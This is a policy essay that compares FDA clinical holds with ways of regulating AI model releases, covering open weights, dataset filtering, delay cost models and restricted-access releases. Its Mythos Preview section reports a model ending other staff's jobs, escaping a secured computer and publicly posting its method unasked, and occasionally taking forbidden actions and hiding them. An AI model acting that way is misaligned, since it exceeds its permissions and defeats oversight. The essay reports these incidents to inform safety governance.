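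This is a much better test than counting refusals, but its result is still a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their software tools simple. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They used the methods of 2025, and an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better methods. A developer of a hosted model could repeat the test each year and withdraw the model if it failed.

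### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable safeguard might be to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on filtered text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

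To avoid working with dangerous information, the team tested the models on "proxy" knowledge, relatively harmless facts that someone with dangerous expertise would also know. The filtered models did far worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, and no better than chance on one question format. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Earlier defenses, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary retraining on unrelated text also quickly undid the best of these earlier defenses but left the filtered models unchanged.

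A filtered model can still read and use a document containing the answer if a user supplies one. Adding another defense helped, but every combination of defenses failed when testers both retrained the model and supplied the document. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment. They think assembling good training material may be harder, since building the proxy dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000.

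OpenAI had tried a weaker form of filtering for gpt-oss, cutting several sources of biology text by about half. The model did roughly as well on biology as a similar one trained without the cut. The two results are compatible, because a model can probably learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. Together they suggest that filtering has to be nearly complete to work. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking, because the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing it.

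A year later, neither line of work had produced a dependable safeguard. The Singapore Consensus still listed resistance to harmful retraining as a research goal, and AISI wrote in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

### Why developers publish anyway

The benefits of open weights are substantial, and some come from the same properties as the risks.

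Researchers can examine and alter an open model in ways that developers of closed models rarely permit. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does inside them, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) says small companies, nonprofits and individuals also benefit from being able to build on earlier work.

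Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Established businesses have moved more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that in one large sample of companies paying for AI, 6.1% bought access through platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January.

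Finally, users of an open model do not depend on one supplier. An order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would not cut off a hospital that runs published weights on its own machines. Nobody else can switch the model off, which protects the hospital but makes the regulator's job harder.

Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, accepts much of this. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning them.

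### Should only the added risk count?

Defenders of open release often argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, the harm a new model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If a search engine or an older open model already gives attackers the same help, holding back a new model deprives the public of its benefits and protects almost nobody. Anthropic made a similar argument about the flaw in Fable 5.

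The argument is sound for a single release if the comparison is fair. A closed model is a doubtful baseline because its developer can fix a weakness or ban a user, so an open model adds risk even if its abilities are the same. Other open models and tools that attackers can keep are a better baseline.

Measuring each release against existing open models works less well over a long series of releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable of causing some harm than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after fifteen releases the capability has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Because nobody can recall the earlier models, the baseline never falls. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

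The US government's main study of the subject, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that government monitor open models, build the capacity to respond quickly and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. The finding was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a quick response can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. To be useful, the monitoring would have to identify a danger before publication.

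Policy moved further toward openness in July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models. By July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both firms opposed such bans. A ban on Chinese open models would have restricted law-abiding users, while attackers would have kept their copies.

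### When is waiting worth its cost?

A calculation shows how much irreversibility matters to the case for delay. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 units of harm a week. Delaying release by four weeks forgoes 10 units of benefit a week. If the flaw exists, the developer has a 50% chance of finding it during the delay and, if it is found, repairs it before release.

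Let q be the chance of a flaw, d the chance that the wait finds it, h the weekly harm and T the number of weeks the harm would last. The wait averts an expected harm of

q × d × h × T

With these numbers, waiting averts 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 × T units of harm, or 2.5 units for every week the harm would have lasted. It also loses 4 × 10 = 40 units, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would last more than 16 weeks. Waiting averts 5 units if the model is hosted and the developer would withdraw it after two weeks, but 250 units if published weights would stay harmful for 100 weeks.

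The numbers are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harm averted, hosted | Harm averted, open weights | Cost of waiting | Worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 250 | 40 | Open weights only |
| The chance of a flaw is 0.5% | 0.5 | 25 | 40 | Neither |
| The chance of a flaw is 50% | 50 | 2,500 | 40 | Both |
| The wait finds 1 flaw in 10 | 1 | 50 | 40 | Open weights only |
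| Each week of waiting costs 70 units | 5 | 250 | 280 | Neither |
| Existing tools already allow 90% of the harm | 0.5 | 25 | 40 | Neither |
| The hosted flaw goes unnoticed for 20 weeks | 50 | 250 | 40 | Both |

For open weights, waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of a flaw is below 0.8%, the tests find fewer than 8% of flaws, or existing tools already allow more than 84% of the harm. For the hosted model, even a perfect test would avert only 10 units of harm. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw exceeded 40%.

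Theft can change the result for a hosted model. If there were a one-in-seven chance that someone would steal the flawed model's weights and use them to do harm for 100 weeks, the expected duration of harm would rise from 2 weeks to about 16, and waiting would just break even.

The most doubtful assumption is the 100 weeks. Files last indefinitely, but the estimate should include only the time during which they cause harm that would not have happened anyway. Defenders also adapt, and if they reduced the weekly harm by a tenth each week, the total would equal only ten weeks of harm at the initial rate, and waiting would avert 25 units.

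Rival releases have a similar effect. Suppose a developer published weights as capable as the best closed model, and other open models caught up after four to seven months, the lag that AISI measured for cyberattacks. If those models were equally dangerous, the wait would avert about 43 to 76 units, which is far less than 250 but still enough to justify the wait. If a rival would publish such a model within eight weeks anyway, the wait would avert 20 units and would not be worth it.

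Each developer has an excuse not to wait, because someone else will soon publish something similar. One developer's delay would prevent little of the harm, but if they all reason this way, the harm continues. A rule that applied to all of them would prevent more harm than their separate estimates add up to, but most of the leading open models now come from China, where a US rule would not apply.

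The calculation can also help decide how long to wait. Suppose each additional four weeks of testing finds half of the remaining flaws. For open weights that would be harmful for 100 weeks, the first four weeks of testing avert 250 units of harm, the next four 125, the third four 62.5 and the fourth 31.25. Every four weeks of waiting also loses 40 units, so the best wait is about twelve weeks. FDA's thirty days may be too short for a release that nobody can undo, even if it is too long for one that a developer can quickly withdraw.

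### What suspension can still do

A power to suspend a model has almost no effect once its weights are published. A government could order the developer to remove its own copy and stop releasing new versions, and could put pressure on sharing sites and on companies that run open models for others. This might reduce casual use of the largest models, which need specialized hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right points. But small models run on a laptop, and a hostile government can buy or rent the hardware for large ones.

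Almost all the protection that a hold could offer therefore depends on the decision made before publication. The current US review is hard to understand on safety grounds, because it reportedly exempts American open-weight models but covers hosted models, which their developers can withdraw (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

A strategic argument for the exemption is that if delays discourage American developers from publishing, more people will use Chinese models, whose safeguards may be weaker. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, partly to avoid leaving the field to China. That risk is a good reason to keep any review short and predictable, and perhaps to help developers pay for testing. It is a weaker reason for having no review,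 since a dangerous American model would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one.

A compulsory delay would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. A US licensing system would still not bind Moonshot, but China's government could delay the company's releases. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

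## Whether limited access can serve as a trial

A developer can run millions of stored prompts through a model without exposing anyone, but it can learn how the model behaves when people use it only by giving them access. Starting with a small, selected group seems to offer a way to learn this with the risk of a drug trial rather than that of a mass release. Developers have tried this several times, mostly in 2026. It has worked fairly well as a precaution but less well for predicting the effects of a wider release.

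### An early attempt

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, over nine months in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, after OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

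The fear looks excessive now. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless but still considers the concern reasonable at the time, since OpenAI didn't know what it had. The release was an odd trial because OpenAI published the weights at each step, so anyone could get the current version and nobody could recall it. It resembled a drug trial that raises the dose in steps without limiting the number of subjects.

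In a WIRED article that August, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for digital clinical trials. This suggested a different method, since a drug-style trial would limit the number of people exposed as well as the strength of the product.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came much closer to that. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. The *System Card* (2026) notes that Anthropic's safety policy did not require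 the restriction.

Anthropic's employees had used the model first. Before letting an early version into its internal coding tools, the company held it back for 24 hours while teams ran about a dozen quick sets of tests. It had never done this with a model before. The teams replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on February 24.

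Monitoring of internal use then turned up a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, it ended every similar job that other staff were running. In a test, a simulated user told it to break out of a secured computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, it appeared to recognize that an action was forbidden, took it anyway and tried to hide it. Anthropic adjusted the training with these incidents in mind and believes the final version is much improved, though not free of such behavior.

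The 24-hour test missed the worst of this behavior. Anthropic's automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and rare failures appear only across many such sessions. The short deadline also focused attention on the most blatant faults. Any limited stage would have another problem, because a small test group keeps the risk down but can't supply the variety of situations in which a model goes wrong.

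Anthropic used classifiers to monitor the outside partners' requests for three kinds of potential cyber misuse. These ranged from building computer worms, which is almost never innocent, to looking for vulnerabilities, which usually is. Anthropic did not block flagged requests, because defenders need to do many of the things attackers do. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

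According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing*, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Repairs came more slowly. The projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

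On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and knew of no other developer that had. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class that it described as "safe for general use". The published record doesn't show what changed that week. The safeguards may have passed their last tests, or the earlier text may have been out of date when it appeared.

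Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, was an upgrade to Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The partners had therefore spent nine weeks with a different model from the one the public got. A drug company that tested one compound and wanted to sell a stronger, related one would have to start testing again.

Restricted access has since become a regular part of Anthropic's business. In August, the company put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning product and announced plans to add it to partners' security tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). When Fable 5.1 went on general release in September, Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost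 structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security teams could apply for. This now looks more like prescription-only sale, where buyers are always checked, than like a trial, which ends in a decision.

### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI has run similar programs. Hart (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialized for security work, would go first to a select group of "cyber defenders" rather than to the general public. OpenAI had already run "trusted access" schemes for vetted professionals.

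The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 began instead with two White House offices, which asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Quartz (2026) reported that there were initially 20 partners and that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI executives could not share how the White House was deciding, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

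OpenAI announced the preview on June 26 and said it was restricting access in response to a government request (Fortune, 2026). The company said this was not how it preferred to release models. The restriction had ended by July 8. Axios reported that a White House official then disputed that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one.

The limited release was hardly a trial. The government wanted time to test the model, and the 20 customers had no evident part in the testing. Nobody claims to have made the final decision, so outsiders can't tell what evidence ended the restriction. The Cato Institute fairly complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

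### Anthropic stops at the last stage

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. It applies to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to vetted partners.

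The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that it could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

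Like a clinical hold, the release pause should end when Anthropic has corrected a known deficiency, not on a set date. But Anthropic named the deficiency and will also judge the repair, and FDA would not let a sponsor do both. Outsiders may get a better view than before because Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with access like that of employees. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes requiring such evaluators by law.

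### What would make a limited release a trial?

Limiting a release to a small number of users makes it safer, but to learn from it, the developer also has to decide in advance what it is looking for and how it will act on what it finds. Six conditions seem necessary for limited access to serve as a trial, and Mythos Preview met only some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | Mythos Preview | Met? |
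|---|---|---|---|
| Defined group | The developer knows who has access and why | About 50 organizations that maintain important software, later about 200 | Mostly |
| Informed participants | Users know the known risks | A detailed public account of the model's misbehavior, with advice on where not to use it | Yes |
| Chosen measures of harm | The developer decides beforehand which harms to count, and counts them | Classifiers watched for misuse, but the May results count flaws found | Partly |
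| Fixed observation period | Nobody widens access until enough time has passed for harm to appear | A public report due within 90 days; a related model on general release after 63 | No |
| Stopping rule | A result, set in advance, that suspends access | None in the launch announcement | No |
| Rule for widening | Results that would justify admitting more users | Security requirements for new partners; stronger safeguards before general release, with no stated measure of strength | Partly |

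Anthropic wanted the release to give defenders a head start and never called it a trial. The low marks don't count against the release for that purpose, but they matter if someone cites it as evidence that developers can already recreate trial conditions.

The gap in measuring harm is probably the most serious. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes a 1937 drug disaster that shows why. An American company's laboratory passed a new liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous until patients began to die, and more than 100 did. Finding ten thousand software flaws is much better evidence of usefulness than a pleasant flavor, but it is equally poor evidence about harm. Anthropic's May update gives no count of classifier alerts, or of damaging actions the model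 took on partners' systems without being asked.

Anthropic could have filled the gaps with little effort by promising to count such actions, suspend access after, say, three serious ones, and admit the next 150 organizations only after eight weeks below that number. Counting would have been the hard part, because a developer sees the requests that reach its model but not everything that happens afterward on a bank's servers. It would have to rely on partners to report, as a drug sponsor relies on investigators.

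### *Certified Safe* and its checkpoints

If developers don't write such rules themselves, a regulator could. *Certified Safe* works out how, taking its design mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Its process has four steps:

1. Before training any model that will use more than a set amount of computing power, the developer needs the regulator's authorization. This covers the model's details, the training schedule, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and agreed safety and security measures.
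2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, item by item, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterward.

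The best feature of this scheme is that the two sides settle the requirements before they have the final results, so a developer can't choose its measures to suit the outcome. The process, as summarized, doesn't require a stage with a few real users, but a regulator could write one into the deployment card, along with the number of users and the evidence needed to raise that number.

The checkpoints also begin much earlier than FDA's. *Certified Safe* argues for oversight from early development onward, partly because a model could be stolen and partly because a firm might use it internally without permission. The Mythos incidents support this, since the model had already damaged work inside Anthropic before any partner signed up.

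The same case also exposes weaknesses in forecasting a model's abilities before training and in the experiments run on it. Anthropic combines its benchmark scores into an index, which rose 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where one places the change in trend. A forecast based on the older trend would have been too low. Anthropic, a careful company with full access to its own model, passed the model on a set of tests that missed its worst behavior, though it allowed only a day for them. A regulator with more time might do better, but it would need experiments that can imitate weeks of real work.

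*Certified Safe* acknowledges much of this. The difficulties it lists include writing a complete set of requirements, designing reliable experiments, finding a better filter than computing power, and keeping the burden on industry low. It recommends starting work on evaluations and release conditions well before any approval law.

### What the chosen users can't reveal

Even if a developer met all six conditions, its results would describe only the people it had chosen, who differ from the public in important ways. Anthropic considered its tests of ordinary conversation, including those on users' wellbeing, less relevant to Mythos Preview because so few people would use it. That was sensible, but it means the company learned almost nothing from the release about how such a model affects someone who is lonely or psychotic.

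The partners differed even more from attackers. They had no reason to look for ways around the safeguards, and the classifiers blocked nothing for cybersecurity anyway. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, which was a good idea because safeguards need their own trial. But testers can only partly stand in for attackers, since those who tested Fable's safeguards before launch missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers soon found.

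Access can also leak to people the developer did not approve. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release, apparently with help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic was investigating. A leak like this is worse than a trial subject giving pills to a friend, because one user of such a model can harm many other people, and the developer no longer knows who is using it.

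Even well-behaved users can burden people who never joined the trial. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down had not enrolled, yet they had to deal with the reports, and each serious flaw remained open to attack until somebody fixed it. Some limited releases, like laboratory tests, therefore need containment, which a list of approved users doesn't provide.

Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the product. One job applicant who writes cover letters with a chatbot may gain an advantage, but if all applicants do, employers stop trusting the letters. A trial with a thousand applicants would show only the advantage. The same is true of schoolwork, and perhaps of political persuasion. Running the trial for longer would not help, because the group would still be too small.

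Competition also limits how long a trial can last. In 2019, two researchers from Brown University trained and published their own version of the full GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released its model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would take up between a sixth and a third of such a lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Stages that last weeks fit much more easily into a lead of months, but a developer that wanted to observe slow effects on its users would soon run out of time.

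### Is a partial trial still worth having?

Limited access can probably serve as a trial, even if it doesn't predict everything. It is good at catching failures that appear quickly, in ordinary work, among people who will report them. Six weeks of monitored use inside Anthropic caught such failures in Mythos Preview, and the company changed how it trained the model as a result. In one case the model shut down other people's jobs, which nobody had to foresee in order to notice.

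A limited stage also loses less benefit than waiting, since some people get the model in the meantime. In the earlier example, a four-week delay lost 40 units of benefit and was worthwhile only if the harm would last more than 16 weeks. If chosen users got 30% of the benefit during those four weeks, the loss would fall to 28 units and the break-even point to about 11 weeks. This assumes that the stage finds as many flaws as the delay would have and that the chosen users cause no harm.

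The right share depends on the model. If a model is mainly useful for finding flaws in widely used software, the few organizations that maintain the software can capture much of the benefit, and 30% may be too low. A stage with a few thousand users would capture almost none of the benefit of a chatbot meant for everyone. An open-weight developer can also limit access at first by hosting its model for a chosen group, while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

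The main danger is that a developer will treat a limited-access stage with no apparent problems as proof of safety, much as OpenAI trusted its small user test of GPT-4o. A rule for widening access could reduce that danger if it also listed the harms that the stage could not have revealed, such as determined attacks or effects on vulnerable users, and required another check for each before general release.

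## Which features of the clinical hold still make sense for AI

A regulator could borrow parts of the clinical hold for AI, but it would need to know why each part exists. FDA explained most of these parts in March 1987, when it rewrote its rules for drug trials and answered more than 50 public comments. Some of its reasons apply to any risky product, but others assume that a trial exposes few people and that FDA will review the drug again before anyone can sell it.

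### Why FDA kept early review light

FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987) is based on the principle that the agency should regulate different stages of research differently. In Phase 1 it would review only the safety of subjects, and in later phases it would also review whether a study could produce useful evidence. One commenter objected to this approach, arguing that a badly designed experiment is unsafe by definition because it puts people at risk for nothing. Another thought FDA should not intervene in a sponsor's research program unless patients were at risk.

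FDA defended the narrow Phase 1 review mainly as a way to leave scientists room for creativity. It added that about 80% of early investigations never lead to an application to sell the drug, so making sure each had the best possible design would waste effort. Phase 1 results also rarely decide whether a drug reaches the market, because larger trials supersede them.

FDA kept the clinical hold procedure informal because its reviewers have little time. A study may start thirty days after filing, and the sponsor can later change it considerably without another wait. FDA therefore refused commenters' requests for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of other holds. It also refused one commenter's request that holds unrelated to subjects' safety or rights take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals.

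One commenter objected to the automatic start because part of the thirty days is spent moving the file from the mail room to the scientists. FDA replied that the period had rarely been too short and that, when it was, the sponsor had always agreed to wait.

Much of this depends on exposing few people at first and reviewing the product again later. The 80% figure supports a light review only because a failed drug goes no further and a promising one comes back to FDA. A model on general release faces no later review. The argument about creativity applies well to research inside an AI company and to small pilots, but less well to a finished product. The argument about time is partly circular, since reviewers are short of time because the rules let a study start after thirty days. A legislature could give AI examiners more time or hire more of them.

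Drug sponsors are also willing to wait partly because they will need FDA's approval again. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants FDA to think well of it when its next drug comes up. An AI developer that needs no approval has less reason to cooperate, although the export-control order on Fable 5 presumably gave every US developer some reason to.

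### Eight features and what they depend on

The table shows whether each feature of the hold depends on one of the special conditions of a trial, and whether it would work for a model that could do serious damage.

| Feature | Depends on | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act before exposure | None of the four conditions | Survives | Survives, and provides nearly all the protection |
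| Permission by default when the clock runs out | Small numbers, monitoring, stoppability and a later gate | Survives altered: silence permits only a small step | Fails |
| Sponsor's duty to supply enough information | None | Survives | Survives altered: tests must cover the model with its safeguards removed |
| Power to suspend | Stoppability | Survives, with care for existing users | Fails |
| Risk to subjects as the test | Consent, and harm that stays with the people enrolled | Survives altered: bystanders count too | Survives altered: bystanders and modified copies count |
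| Fast order, written reasons within thirty days | Small numbers, since few people lose by the wait | Survives altered: reasons within days | Survives altered: reasons early enough to guide repairs |
| Thirty-day answer to a full response | None | Survives | Survives |
| Route of appeal | Small stakes and a continuing relationship | Survives altered: an independent reviewer | Survives altered: the hold stays in force meanwhile |

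The power to act before people are exposed is the feature of the clinical hold that transfers best to AI. It does not require the exposed group to be small or consenting, and a small or consenting group needs it less.

### What the developer must hand over

The FDA can put a study on hold because the file contains too little information to judge the risk. The company then has to supply the missing information, which makes sense because it knows its product best. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI, where only the developer has the training records and the logs of what earlier users typed.

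A regulator can ask for too much information. In 1987 a commenter wanted sponsors to submit raw data so that reviewers could check the sponsor's interpretation. FDA declined, partly because irrelevant material could overwhelm its reviewers. It preferred detailed reports on the most important tests, and it let the amount of toxicology and chemistry information depend on the proposed study. An AI regulator could likewise ask for less evidence before a developer releases a model to fifty firms than before it publishes the weights. A developer that wants to publish weights should submit results from tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, in which its own staff tried to make the model dangerous.

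As Carpenter and Ezell argue, nobody can yet list all the harms of frontier AI or say how likely they are. Testers tend to look for what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

If nobody can measure a model's risk, an agency might always find the information insufficient and hold every model forever. The drug rules limit this danger by checking whether a filing contains enough of the information listed in another section of the rules, according to eCFR. An AI law could likewise list the required tests. A developer that had run and reported every test on the list would have met its duty, and the agency would need some sign of danger to hold the model. If examiners thought of a better test, they could add it to the list for later filings.

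That protects developers from endless demands, but it leaves the public exposed to harms that aren't on the list. Some of that exposure seems unavoidable. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the strictest response because someone can imagine the end of the world.

An AI law would also have to settle when a modified model counts as a new one. FDA faced a similar question with studies of drugs already on sale. Under the 1987 rule, a researcher could use such a drug in a new way without filing an IND if, among other conditions, the change didn't significantly increase the risk or make the risk less acceptable. FDA thought that putting a tablet's contents into a capsule would rarely matter, but it presumed that any switch to an intravenous form would.

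Changes to AI systems differ in similar ways. Teaching a chatbot to write shorter replies is like changing a tablet to a capsule, while letting it run programs on the open internet is closer to injecting a drug into the bloodstream. A regulator could publish a list of changes that always require a new filing, such as new tools, much longer periods of unsupervised work, or a large amount of further training.

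Such a list would work better than asking developers to judge whether a change is risky. Commenters complained in 1987 that "significantly" was too vague, and FDA offered to advise researchers who asked. But a developer won't ask about a change it thinks is harmless. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic to have little effect. Even a good list would miss some updates like that one, so the regulator would also need reports of problems after release.

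Most people who modify an open-weight model could not file a competent safety report, so the original filing would also have to cover their changes.

### Whose injuries count

An ordinary hold protects subjects from an unreasonable and significant risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the benefit. In 1987, FDA described acceptable risk in terms of a patient's willingness to take it for the sake of the treatment. That reasoning fails when a model's user gets the benefit and a stranger suffers the attack.

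Drug law has one broader ground for a hold, but only for studies not designed to be adequate and well controlled. FDA may stop such a study if its Commissioner, the head of the agency, determines that the study would not be in the public interest. A division director, or someone acting for the director, orders ordinary holds. Most limited releases of AI models would count as uncontrolled studies, so the public-interest ground is a closer precedent for protecting outsiders than the usual grounds.

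But "public interest" is too loose for AI. An official could use it against a model whose political answers they disliked. A better test would cover an unreasonable and significant risk of death, serious injury or major damage to anyone, whether or not they use the model, and would require the agency to explain how the harm might happen.

Carpenter and Ezell add that harms from AI may spread like an infection, which makes other countries' rules matter more than they do for drugs. A developer can move to a country with weaker rules and the results can still reach everyone, which limits what a hold in one country can achieve. But stricter rules sometimes prevail. European drug regulation was once less demanding than America's, and Carpenter and Ezell report that it moved toward the American standard.

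### When the clock runs out

An investigational new drug application (IND) was once officially called a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". In 1987 a commenter worried that the word "application" would mislead sponsors into thinking they needed approval. FDA kept the word because almost everybody already used it, but defined it to mean the same as the old title. Legally, a sponsor tells FDA what it is going to do, and FDA has thirty days to object.

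If FDA misses the deadline for a Phase 1 trial, the study may expose up to about 80 people, whereas a hosted model might reach 100 million if an AI regulator missed its deadline. That difference is a reason to require a positive decision for AI, though not a decisive one, because a late decision would also withhold the model's benefits from 100 million people.

Suppose each of N users gains b a week from a sound model and loses h a week from a flawed one, and the chance of a flaw is q. The agency finishes its review L weeks late, always finds the flaw if there is one, and can then withdraw the model. Compared with making everyone wait, letting the model out at the deadline has an expected value of

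N × L × [(1 − q) × b − q × h]

This is positive when q is less than b/(b + h), whatever the value of N. For example, if the weekly harm from a flawed model is 99 times the weekly benefit of a sound one, permission by default is better as long as the chance of a flaw is below 1%, whether N is 80 people or 100 million.

The number of people exposed also changes how much it is worth spending to decide on time. If twenty extra reviewers working for two weeks cost $200,000, that is $2,500 for each of 80 trial subjects but a fifth of a cent for each of 100 million users. FDA could reasonably economize on reviewing early trials, but a government with the power to hold mass releases should hire enough people to meet its deadlines.

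Irreversibility has a larger effect on the choice of default. Once the weights are public, a late review can find the flaw but can't end the harm. If the agency is two weeks late and the harm would last 100 weeks, releasing at the deadline gains only two weeks of benefit but risks 100 weeks of harm. With the same values for b and h, permission by default is better only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 5,000. The formula also leaves out bystanders, who share the harm but not necessarily the benefit. Including them would lower both thresholds.

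For dangerous open-weight models, the better precedent is emergency research without consent, which can't start until FDA authorizes it in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires FDA to give a written decision within thirty days, but if FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still can't start the research.

If a release needs explicit approval, an overworked or hostile agency can block it by doing nothing, and the developer has no reasons to contest. Permission by default forces the agency to object openly, which is valuable however many people are at risk. If AI law requires approval instead, it should include another safeguard against inaction, such as a public record of overdue decisions and a right to ask a court to order the agency to decide.

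As a compromise, if the agency misses its deadline, the developer of a hosted model could expand from, say, 1,000 users to 10,000, but not to the whole public. The developer would get some benefit from the delay, and exposure would stay within ten times the number of users already observed. This would suit models whose main risk is harm to ordinary users that appears quickly. It would not suit a model that is mainly dangerous in the hands of a few attackers. For that model, a missed deadline should at most allow the developer to give access to more vetted organizations.

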